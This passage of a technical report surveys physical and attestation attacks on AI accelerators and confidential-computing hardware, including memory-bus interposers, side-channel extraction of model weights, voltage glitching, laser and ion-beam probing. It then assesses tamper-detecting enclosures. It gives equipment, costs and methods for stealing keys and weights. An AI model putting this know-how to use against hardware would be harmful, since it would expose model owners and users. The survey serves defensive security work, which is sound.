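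The effect on GPU attestation is the most relevant result for accelerators. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. The applications they tested accepted both reports and ran with no TEE protection. The GPU's identity key was still secret, and its report was correct. But an owner who relied on the two reports would have sent the model's data key to an unprotected machine, and the attacker would have had no reason to open a GPU.

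### The manufacturers' replies and later attacks

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel also considers such attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel recommended an optional integrity mode against Battering RAM and advised customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they rely on.

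A fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption engine through an update. The weakness comes from a deliberate trade-off. SGX on personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 MB, and Intel gave up some guarantees to protect up to 1 TB on servers. A company that decides to encrypt HBM will be similarly tempted to cut back on version numbers. Deterministic encryption would expose the weights less than the prompts, because weights stay unchanged in memory and give an observer little to compare, whereas prompts and intermediate results change all the time.

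*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) shows that attackers can also exploit stale data. It describes an interposer with $159 of parts that works at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. The interposer silently discards some of the CPU's writes, so the CPU later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. If the CPU kept an up-to-date version number and used it in decryption, the old data would decrypt to noise.

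The DDRop attack exposed the memory of a victim's virtual machine on Intel's TDX, but according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this works only in TDX's default mode. In the stronger integrity mode, the attackers could still forge the start-up record of a virtual machine they controlled, and that machine then passed attestation as a trusted one.

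| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Key for forging SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | A TDX virtual machine's memory and forged attestation |

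These interposers undermine the CPU half of NVIDIA's arrangement. They do not fit HBM, which has no socket, so reading an accelerator's memory requires other methods.

Some operators responded by checking where servers are. Secret Labs, whose network was among TEE.fail's targets, helped start Proof of Cloud, a consortium whose members verify that each other's machines are in professional data centres. The company calls such an attack "effectively impossible" there because providers control and monitor access. *TEE Anchor* claims only that guarded sites offer higher resistance. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that people such as technicians and contractors could still get in, and that suppliers could fit an interposer before delivery. A nation-state can recruit such people, so a guarded building reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

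Attestation alone does not establish location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could divert these connections so that a client checked a genuine server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

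Other attacks on the CPU side need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) breaks SEV-SNP by redirecting the memory traffic of AMD's security processor during start-up, which leaves important protections switched off. The attacker can then read a virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. If an organisation spends heavily on tamper protection for its GPUs but keeps a vulnerable CPU in the trusted set, attackers can target the CPU instead, which is easier.

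### The case for protecting the keys first

Some of these attacks also support a different priority, protecting small secrets such as keys, because stealing one can expose far more than the machine under attack. Reading the memory of a single accelerator exposes only what that accelerator holds. In TEE.fail, one Intel key let the researchers forge reports for any machine. They also attacked one machine to obtain the master key shared by all the machines that check transactions in the Secret network.

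*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) calls the protection of root secrets "the absolute cornerstone of confidential computing". It describes a chain of software attacks that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives the keys that sign a chip's attestation reports from this secret, so newer firmware does not shut out someone who already has it.

Encryption keys are easier to smuggle out than model weights. A thief can copy a 32-byte data key onto a scrap of paper, but has to carry 70 GB of weights out on a device or send them over a network that someone may be watching. If a company encrypts every copy of its model with the same key, a thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only that key to decrypt it.

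These are good reasons to protect the root of trust first, especially as it costs so little. They matter most for cloud services, where customers rely on attestation to judge machines they never see. A forged attestation report is less useful against a company that runs its own data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest giving secrets only to a list of specific CPUs known to be in secure places, and such a company could keep a similar list for its accelerators. Even then, an attacker who extracts a listed chip's identity key could install another chip that passes as the original, so the keys still need protection.

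The damage from a stolen key is sometimes reversible. If someone notices the theft before the thief uses the key, the manufacturer can revoke an identity key, and the owner can re-encrypt the model under a new data key, but nobody can revoke plaintext weights once they are stolen. Protecting the keys blocks the easier attack, but an intruder who can open a running chip could still read the plaintext weights from the compute cores, which is why SR-9 extends tamper protection to the cores.

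The root of trust also helps protect that larger area. In ITX, it can end a job after a security error, clear the cores' memory and disable the encryption keys. A sensor over the compute die would need a controller like this to act on its alarm, and an intruder who had taken over the controller could make it ignore the alarm.

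## Physical attacks that can read a running chip

Most of the tools for reading data out of a working chip come from laboratories that test and repair chips. Some work with the package closed, while others require cutting into the silicon. The table lists them from least to most intrusive, with rough prices for new equipment.

| Attack | Where the intruder needs access | Main equipment | What it yields |
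|---|---|---|---|
| Power and electromagnetic measurement | Beside the package, often with the cooler off | Probe and fast oscilloscope, tens of thousands of dollars | Noisy signals that depend on the data |
| Fault injection | Power or clock lines on the board, or the package surface | Under $100 for a simple voltage glitch, six figures for a laser bench | Errors that can switch off a protection |
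| Tapping links and memory interfaces | Connectors and board wiring | $50 for a simple interposer, six figures for a commercial analyser | The exact bits crossing the link |
| Optical probing | The bare back of the die | Infrared laser microscope, around $1 million | The state of chosen transistors |
| Probing after ion-beam editing | Wires inside the die | Ion-beam machine and fine needles, often over $1 million | The exact bits on a few wires |

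Commercial laboratories rent out laser microscopes and ion-beam machines by the hour, so a university group can afford any of these attacks on a small chip.

### Power and electromagnetic measurement

A transistor draws a small pulse of current when it switches, and the current creates a magnetic field. Changing a register from 0000 to 1111 switches four bits, while changing it from 0000 to 0001 switches one. The chip's power use and electromagnetic field therefore depend slightly on the data, and an attacker can record either without touching the silicon. Engineers call each recording a trace.

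Correlation analysis extracts secrets from traces by testing guesses. Suppose a core multiplies a secret weight by the known inputs 5, 7 and 11, and uses more power when the result has more ones in binary. If the weight is 3, the results are 15, 21 and 33, which have four, three and two ones, so the power should fall. If the weight is 2, the results are 10, 14 and 22, which have two, three and three ones, so the power should rise and then level off. Falling measurements point to 3. Real traces are so noisy that the pattern only appears after thousands or millions of inputs. The attacker must also know the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers.

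In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were apparently the first to extract weights from a GPU by physical measurement. They attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. They replaced the heat sinks with a fan and held a probe near the capacitors beside each chip. Recording took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one. Recovering each weight from the recordings then took five or six minutes of computing.

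NVIDIA's newer GPUs do most of their AI arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which are units for multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from these units for the first time. Tensor Cores do many calculations at once, which normally hides each one in noise. But 16 of the simultaneous calculations used the same weight with different inputs, so the group could add up their predicted effects to get a clearer signal.

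| | *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active compute cores | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Clock speed | 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer | 288, from one layer |

None of these attacks recovered a complete model. The network in *BarraCUDA* has millions of parameters, and even the best result covers well under 1% of them. On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after one layer because each result in the next layer depended on four weights, which meant testing about four billion combinations at a time. *BarraCUDA* describes a full extraction as beyond the researchers' computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users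 to prevent physical access.

The *Kraken* experiments also used an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU running a one-billion-parameter language model, with a pane of glass in between. After collecting two million traces, and assuming that seven weights in a group of eight were already known, the researchers ranked 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In three trials, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They say an attack at this distance isn't practical yet and that metal shielding would prevent it. The shielded racks in the SL5 Standard should be more than enough, since their 100 decibels of shielding reduces signal power by a factor of ten billion.

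Recovering a whole model seems to be much harder than recovering its first layer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), co-written by several of the researchers behind the earlier attacks, used simulated measurements with no noise. Fewer than ten traces were enough to recover an AES key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image network exactly.

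Rounding is one cause. If a chip keeps three digits and its running total is 512, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 leaves the total at 512, so no measurement of the total can distinguish between them. The data in deeper layers also varies less between inputs, which gives the attacker less to compare.

A thief does not need exact weights, because a close copy of a model can work just as well. In the same noise-free simulation, making a copy as accurate as the original took 5,000 traces for the eight-layer network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. A small amount of noise raised the number of traces needed a hundredfold, and with realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. The *Kraken* attack needed far fewer, so better methods could bring these numbers down, although part of the difference arose because the 8-bit weights it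 targeted had only 256 possible values.

A model's architecture is easier to extract than its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured the electromagnetic field above Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator about 1/500 as fast as the H100. They compared the signal from each layer with signals from 5,530 possible layer designs. Across 18 models, the largest with 242 layers, they identified the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy on average. The method takes about three hours per layer and does not recover weights.

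Kurian and colleagues also list an earlier attack, in which Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recovered the structure of neural networks running on four NVIDIA desktop GPUs by using a $3 magnetic sensor on the GPU's power cable. One of the four was the Titan V, which uses the same die design as the V100 data-centre GPU.

Users' text may be easier to steal than a model because there is less of it. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a probe near the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran a small language model. They were 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was writing. For words not in the attack's training data, their top 100 guesses, out of 128,000 possible tokens, included the correct one in 67% of cases. The group had fixed the processor's clock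 speed and the word's position in the reply, which made the task easier.

In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues describe an attack that recovers users' inputs from the Edge TPU. They say that easy access to such devices allows hardware attacks that are not feasible in data centres. That assumption is fair for outsiders, but not for a technician who works in the data centre.

### Fault injection

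A brief voltage drop, an irregular clock pulse, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser flash can make a circuit produce a wrong value or skip an instruction. An attacker can learn about the data indirectly by comparing correct and faulty outputs, and Lee and colleagues describe research that derived a network's parameters this way. But an attacker can gain much more by making the chip skip a security check.

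Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used voltage glitching to attack NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a processor used in cars. A glitch reactivated a start-up program that NVIDIA uses for testing and disables before sale. The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges and extract keys for later stages of the start-up process.

In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues used voltage glitches to run their own code on the security processors of three generations of AMD server CPUs. This let them decrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines and extract keys for forging attestation reports. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues cite such attacks as evidence that the assumptions behind these protected environments do not match real adversaries.

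A glitch lasts less than a microsecond, although attackers may need thousands of tries to get the timing right. Once a glitch disables a protection, the chip's own circuits can send out a 70 GB model as quickly as they loaded it, which takes about 18 seconds on an early H100.

Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a data-centre GPU. Both of the attacks above interfered with start-up, when an accelerator's memory is still empty. An intruder who did the same to an accelerator would have to wait for the owner to load a model. The altered firmware should also fail attestation, unless the intruder had obtained the attestation key or changed the firmware after the chip measured it.

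### Tapping links and memory interfaces

Wires between chips carry data as voltages, which an attacker can record with an interposer or a probe. A good tap captures the exact bits at the link's full speed, unlike a power trace.

The most complete published theft of a model from GPU hardware used a tap of this kind. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) recorded unencrypted PCIe traffic to three NVIDIA desktop GPUs and reconstructed the models that the CPU was sending. The copies had the same architecture, weights and accuracy as the originals. The main difficulty was working out the undocumented command format and putting millions of packets in order.

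Link encryption in confidential mode is designed to stop this attack, but PCIe traffic to an H100 in standard mode and NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs are still exposed.

Encryption also leaves some information visible. Anyone who can see memory addresses and timing can tell when a chip writes a block of results and when it reads them back. According to Lee and colleagues, this reveals the size of each layer's output and where one layer ends and the next begins. Earlier researchers combined bus snooping with electromagnetic measurement to recover neural network structure from an NVIDIA K40, an older data-centre GPU with its memory chips on the circuit board.

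The 2025 memory-bus attacks used devices that plug into a memory socket, which HBM doesn't have. No one appears to have published a tap on HBM's wiring in a working accelerator.

### Optical probing through the back of the silicon

Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres. An attacker with an infrared microscope can therefore see the transistors through the bare back of a die, where a shield in the front wiring does not block the view.

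A switching transistor occasionally emits a photon. By repeating a computation many times, an attacker with a sensitive detector can collect enough photons to see which transistors are switching and when. In *Simple Photonic Emission Analysis of AES* (2012), Schlösser, Nedospasov and colleagues used this method to recover a full encryption key from a small microcontroller. The emission gets weaker as supply voltages fall, so newer chips are harder to read this way.

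Laser probing gives a stronger signal. The light reflected from a transistor changes slightly with its voltage, so an attacker can read the data passing through one spot by aiming a laser at it. In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues attacked a 28-nanometre Xilinx FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can configure. This FPGA decrypts its configuration file when it starts. They read the decrypted data as it passed through the chip, without thinning or polishing the silicon, and estimated that the attack would take fewer than ten working days.

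A laser can also heat memory cells, which causes tiny changes in current that reveal whether a cell holds a 0 or a 1. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues (2018), in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, read a 256-bit key from the battery-powered memory of a 20-nanometre FPGA in a single measurement. Developing the attack took less than seven hours. The rest of the FPGA was switched off, so any protection that needed main power could not respond.

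In *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2021), Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues read many registers at once from an older, 60-nanometre FPGA. They stopped the clock at a chosen moment and took a laser image in which registers holding 0 looked different from those holding 1. The FPGA had split its secrets into random shares, like the MIT chip described earlier, but the image contained all the shares, so they could still recover the key.

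### Contact with internal wires

A focused ion beam is a narrow stream of charged atoms that can cut features well under a micrometre wide and deposit metal. Chip makers use it to repair prototypes. An attacker can use it to expose an internal wire and build a contact large enough for a needle, or to cut and reconnect wires to change how the circuit behaves.

Christopher Tarnovsky, an American security engineer, announced in 2010 that he had read data from inside an Infineon security chip after about six months of work. He also worked with Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues on attacks through the back of a chip, described in *Breaking and Entering through the Silicon* (2013). They captured decrypted data from a processor's internal bus and, in another experiment, changed the chip's security settings by editing its circuits.

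A needle reads one wire at a time. Published attacks use only a few needles, which is enough for a small processor with an eight-bit bus.

### From small chips to a data-centre accelerator

No published work seems to show anyone extracting weights from a data-centre accelerator with any of these physical methods. However, the power such chips use does vary with the data they process. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites measurements on NVIDIA's A100, in which multiplying matrices of random numbers used 67% more power than multiplying matrices of a single repeated value. Another group found differences of almost 40% on the A100 and repeated some of its tests on an H100. Neither group was trying to extract secrets.

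The H100's size would make the signal harder to use. If every core adds its own independent noise, the number of traces needed grows in proportion to the number of cores. Going from the Orin Nano's 8 cores to the H100's 132 would raise it from 3 million to about 50 million. An H100 running the 70 GB model produces a token every 21 milliseconds, so recording 50 million traces, one per token, would take about 12 days. This estimate assumes that a probe gets an equally clear signal from the much larger package, which nobody has shown. *BarraCUDA* predicts that an attacker would need several probes for a large GPU.

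Computing the weights from those traces would be a bigger problem. At five minutes per weight, 70 billion weights would take one GPU about 670,000 years, or a million GPUs eight months. Deeper models would also need more traces. In the noise-free simulation, the number of traces quadrupled between 8 and 11 layers. At that rate, a model with 80 layers would need about 10¹⁸ traces, which would take around a billion years to record. Language models differ a lot from these image networks, so this extrapolation is not a forecast, but stealing a whole large model this way looks unrealistic with current methods.

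Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights. A thief who already has the public model would need to steal only the additional weights. This makes measurement a more serious threat to customised open models than to a leading company's own model, whose weights are all secret.

Heat is the main practical obstacle to optical probing. An H100 can use 700 watts, and most of the heat leaves through the back of the die, which is also the side that has to be exposed to the microscope. Without its cooler, the chip would overheat and shut down within seconds. But chip makers use liquid cooling or transparent diamond windows to debug powerful processors optically while the chips are running. An intruder could also slow the clock to reduce the heat.

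Small transistors make it harder for an attacker to tell neighbouring circuits apart. An SRAM cell in the H100's generation of chips covers about 0.02 square micrometres. A laser spot one micrometre wide, like the one in the 2017 attack, would cover almost 40 cells. A special lens pressed against the silicon can shrink the spot to about 0.2 micrometres, which is still slightly larger than a cell. Shorter wavelengths give a finer image, but the attacker first has to thin the silicon to a few micrometres without breaking the chip.

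Suppose an attacker overcame this and could read single cells. The H100's 118 MB of on-chip memory covers at least 20 square millimetres, which is about two billion image points at a spacing of 0.1 micrometres. At an optimistic ten microseconds per point, one snapshot would take between five and six hours, and the 600 or so snapshots needed for the whole 70 GB model would take more than four months. To get a data key with the same microscope, the attacker would need to read only 256 cells or registers, and researchers have already done this on a 20-nanometre chip.

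Tapping the HBM directly would require contact with all 5,120 of the H100's memory data lines. Cutting through to each one with an ion beam might take hours. At four hours each, the job would take more than two years, and the chip would have to keep working throughout. Probe needles also disturb fast signals, so the attacker would probably have to slow the memory down.

These estimates are all for an attacker who reads the weights from outside. A successful glitch or circuit edit could instead make the accelerator export its own memory. Changing one security setting might reopen a test port or disable the firewall around HBM, and the chip would then send out 70 GB in seconds. The Tegra X2 attack and the 2013 circuit edit made this kind of change on smaller chips. Whether it would work on an H100 depends on details that NVIDIA has not published, such as how many separate circuits check each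 setting. This is a more plausible way to steal a complete model than measuring the weights one by one.

Voltage glitching leaves a tamper response much less time than a laser or ion-beam attack does. A glitch can come through the ordinary power connections and is over in under a microsecond. Preparing a die for a laser or an ion beam takes hours or days, starting with the removal of the cooler, so sensors have many chances to detect the attack.

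### Unpublished attacks by nation-states

The absence of a published attack that can read an H100 is weak evidence about what nation-states can do, because an intelligence agency with such an attack would keep it secret.

Secret research on such methods has been far ahead of public research before. In 1943, an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that electrical signals from an American encryption machine revealed the messages it was processing. US agencies studied the problem in secret for decades. Public research mostly began in 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed how to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions.

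Academic researchers also have practical reasons to choose other targets. A Jetson board costs a few hundred dollars, while a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands, and invasive experiments tend to destroy several chips. Chip makers have the best equipment and know their own layouts, but they rarely publish what they can read with their debugging tools. A state could buy the same equipment, recruit people who have used it and practise on as many chips as needed.

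*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop with hardware security researchers, concludes that AI hardware used to enforce rules will need protection against physical attacks, possibly by states. It lists this among the problems that still need research.

The wavelength of infrared light and the number of wires in a package limit agencies as much as universities, so these limits are a better guide to what an attacker can do than published research is. They make it very hard to read a large model piece by piece from outside the chip, but they offer little protection for a 32-byte key or a single security setting.

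## Detecting intrusion at the enclosure

An intruder has to get through an accelerator's enclosure before using a probe, a laser or an ion beam on it. A tamper-detecting enclosure acts as a sensor, so it can raise the alarm while the intruder is still cutting. The best-developed examples protect hardware security modules (HSMs), the sealed computers in which banks keep cryptographic keys. Designers cannot simply copy these enclosures, because an HSM runs cool and an accelerator gives off as much heat as a small electric heater.

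### How a mesh senses a hole

Early HSMs had switches that cut the power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that manufacturers added light and tilt sensors because attackers could cut through the casing. But a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable these sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. High-end products eventually had a conductive mesh around the whole working core.

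The mesh is a long, thin conductor that runs back and forth until it covers a sheet. A circuit inside the enclosure sends a small current through the conductor and measures its resistance. If a drill cuts the conductor, the current stops. If a tool connects two neighbouring stretches of the conductor, the current bypasses the length between them and the resistance falls.

The narrower the tracks in a mesh, the smaller the holes it can detect. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that if the tracks and the gaps between them are both *w* wide, a drill is certain to sever a track only if it is at least 3*w* wide. If a second layer of tracks covers the gaps in the first, that minimum is 2*w*. A single layer with 0.1 mm tracks and gaps therefore detects every hole of 0.3 mm or more, and many smaller ones.

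The group knew of no commercial mesh guaranteed to detect anything smaller than 0.3 mm, and considered that limit reasonable for most uses. The shaft of a typical probing needle is about 0.5 mm thick, and a 0.3 mm drill reaches only about 4.5 mm deep. Finer meshes are possible, but they cost more because a single manufacturing defect can ruin a sheet.

An intruder can also try to wire around part of the mesh and then remove that part. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, calculate the effect for a mesh 100 mm square when someone bypasses a patch 5 mm square:

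(5 × 5) ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.25%

The total resistance changes by less than about 0.4%. Copper's resistance changes by about that much per degree, so a simple monitor can't distinguish this change from the effect of a temperature change of less than one degree.

Measuring capacitance makes such a bypass harder. Where two tracks cross with a thin insulator between them, they store a small electric charge. Their capacitance is

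*C* = *εA* ÷ *d*

where *A* is the area of overlap, *d* is the distance between the tracks and *ε* depends on the insulator. A hole removes some of the overlap and lowers *C*. The values are so small that a bypass wire, or even a metal object nearby, also disturbs them.

### IBM's cryptographic coprocessors

IBM has developed its enclosures over several generations. In the mid-1980s, its µABYSS system had fine wire wound loosely around the electronics and embedded in epoxy. An attacker who slowly wore away the epoxy could expose the wires without breaking them, then bypass them.

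The IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, had a mesh of four overlapping zigzag conductors inside a urethane sheet. IBM surrounded the sheet with a chemically similar filling, so that anyone cutting into the device would struggle even to find the conductors. Inside the mesh, an aluminium shield and a power supply filter blocked the electromagnetic and power signals that an intruder could otherwise measure. The shield had to be inside the mesh because an intruder could otherwise cut a slot in it and use the slot as an antenna.

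Immler and colleagues examined a successor, the 4765. Its envelope encloses the electronics on every side and has four layers of tracks, which are no more than 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The track layout differs between devices, so an intruder who takes one apart cannot rely on finding the same layout in another.

A competing HSM from HP had a much coarser mesh, a single loop with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. Versions of it still passed levels 3 and 4 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. A buyer concerned about small holes therefore needs to know the track width as well as the certification level.

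From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 but never found a way through its hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. Those flaws let someone with access to the host computer extract keys by sending ordinary commands, which a mesh can't prevent.

The failed attempts are good evidence that the enclosure could stop a skilled university group, but weaker evidence that it could stop a state. Petrie and Aarne, who survey secure enclosures in their flexHEG report, know of no public break of the IBM devices now on sale. But they think nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

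### Batteries and environmental sensors

A mesh can detect intrusion only while its monitoring circuit has power, so HSMs carry a battery, which also powers the memory that holds the keys. The battery lets the monitor respond at once, even when the rest of the device is off. But Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the tiny current such a battery can spare makes sensitive measurement difficult.

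The battery also makes HSMs awkward to transport. The factory has to switch on the alarm before shipping, and heat, cold or vibration on the way can set it off. The 4765 has an operating range of 10 to 35 °C, while an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C. Suppliers typically send such devices by priority freight in insulated boxes with gel packs. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

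An accelerator needs less from a battery than an HSM does, because it normally has mains power and its owner can reload the weights after an interruption. The battery would have to keep the alarm and the erasure circuit working if an intruder cut the power, and make it possible to tell whether someone opened the enclosure during shipping or storage.

For shipping and storage, tamper evidence might be enough. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) proposes building shape-memory materials into chip packages. The materials would change irreversibly when someone tampers with the package, and would need no power.

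Other sensors cover attacks that leave the mesh intact. A temperature sensor can detect freezing, which makes memory keep its contents after the power goes off. Radiation can also imprint data in memory. Light inside a sealed case suggests a hole, and an unusual voltage suggests an attempt to cause a fault. The 4767, a later IBM model, combines its mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, because an intruder could otherwise disable them all by disabling a single central monitor.

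More sensors also mean more false alarms. If each accelerator in a data centre of 100,000 gave one false alarm every ten years, the operator would get about 27 a day, and each could interrupt a training run that spans thousands of chips. At the same rate, a bank with a dozen HSMs would get about one a year.

### Covers that generate a key

Immler and colleagues tried to eliminate the battery by deriving the key from the enclosure. Their cover is a physically unclonable function (PUF) like the one in the MIT chip, except that the random variations are in the enclosure. If someone damages the cover, it no longer produces the right key, even if the damage happened while the device was off.

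The prototype is a flexible circuit 140 mm square. Sixteen electrodes on one layer cross 16 on another, which gives 256 measuring points. The circuit groups the electrodes on one layer into eight pairs and measures the difference within each pair against each electrode on the other layer, which yields 8 × 16 = 128 values. Taking differences removes variations that affect the whole sheet. At start-up, software rounds the values, corrects small errors and derives the key that decrypts the device's stored data. While the device is running, the same electrodes act as an alarm.

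A 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one electrode on each layer. One of them contributes to 16 values and the other to eight, and they have one value in common:

16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values destroyed

Each value contributes at least 3.46 bits to the secret, so the intruder loses about 80 bits and would have to try up to 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations. In one drilling test, 47 of the 128 values changed. The simple check for broken tracks also detected every hole that severed an electrode, and the researchers had to switch it off to continue their measurements.

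Temperature complicates the design. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analyzes measurements from these covers and shows that warming one from 20 to 60 °C moved most values by up to 700 units and a few by as much as 1,500. Immler and colleagues count a value as destroyed by drilling once it moves by 500. Error correction strong enough to cope with heat may therefore also undo the changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues designed a code that, in simulation, left an intruder who had drilled the cover still missing 100 bits of a 306-bit secret. A cover close to a powerful accelerator could undergo large temperature swings whenever the workload changed.

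PUF covers have two further weaknesses when the device is running. Petrie and Aarne say that deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless faster sensors work alongside it. An accurate laboratory circuit took 50 milliseconds to measure the entire cover once, and an H100 can read a 70 GB model from memory twice in that time. The derived key also travels over ordinary wires and sits in ordinary registers, where a microprobe or laser could read it. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those registers without first destroying the cover.

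A cover based on a physical unclonable function (PUF) can protect a switched-off device and its encrypted files without a battery. A running accelerator still needs a continuous alarm, and it needs a separate way to erase its memory because destroying the key does not erase weights that have already been decrypted.

### Radio sensing inside the case

Covering a whole server with fine mesh would be expensive. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) instead uses two antennas inside a metal case. Radio waves from one antenna bounce off the walls and components before reaching the other, so the received signal depends on the position of everything inside and changes when someone pushes a needle through the lid.

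The system first records the signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. It then repeats the measurement and calculates a distance at each frequency:

*d* = 1 − 2*HH*₀ ÷ (*H*² + *H*₀²)

*H*₀ is the original strength and *H* the new one. If nothing has changed, *d* is 0. If the strength has doubled, *d* is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The system averages these distances and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. To reduce false alarms, it ignores the 30% of frequencies that fluctuate most during normal operation.

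In an empty metal box, the group could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. They then tested a working server for ten days under changing loads, with a robot inserting a 1 mm needle 40 mm deep through pre-drilled holes. The lid had 170 usable holes, but 53 were over areas that the radio waves covered poorly. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the other 117 holes without a false alarm. Radio chips costing under $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

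A third of the usable holes were thus outside the protected area. More antennas could help, but detection is also weak close to the walls, and the underside of the server's main board was probably exposed. A single reading took 250 milliseconds with laboratory equipment and 700 with the cheap radios, and the prototype averaged ten readings. The group had not tried to speed this up. All the needles were metal, and a plastic one with a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

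*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of these problems with a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer. Software switches each reflector between two states, which changes the pattern of echoes. Random settings make it harder for an intruder to transmit a signal that cancels out a needle's effect. Well-chosen settings can also reduce the disturbance from a cooling fan.

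| Reflectors | Fan and threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | Fan on, threshold set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random settings | Fan on, threshold set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to the fan | Fan on, threshold set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to the fan | Fan on, threshold set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

These tests used a band only 20 megahertz wide, which is easier to fit within radio regulations than the original 7 gigahertz. But radio sensing missed about a fifth of the needles, which is too many for it to be the only defence against a well-equipped intruder. It seems more useful as an inexpensive second layer around a finer enclosure.

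### A moving mesh

Götte and Scheuermann make a coarse mesh harder to attack by spinning it around the computer. An intruder would have to work on a moving target or stop it without setting off an alarm. A sensor on the mesh measures its acceleration,

*a* = *ω*²*r*

where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions per minute and 10 cm from the axis, this is more than 100 times the Earth's gravity. Halving the speed reduces the acceleration to a quarter, a change that even an ordinary sensor can detect. To keep a tool over the same 5 mm patch for ten seconds, an intruder would have to match the speed to about 50 parts per million.

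The rotating mesh can have long gaps that let a fan blow air through it, provided the mesh sweeps over every part of the computer once per turn. A technician can also stop the mesh, make a repair and restart it, whereas a conventional HSM is sealed in resin.

The prototype has room for one or two Raspberry Pi computers. It spun at more than 1,000 revolutions per minute, but it vibrated and the builders had to clamp it to a bench. They tested its power supply, data links and acceleration sensor, but did not test it against a real attack. The area near the shaft remains a weak spot because the mesh moves slowly there.

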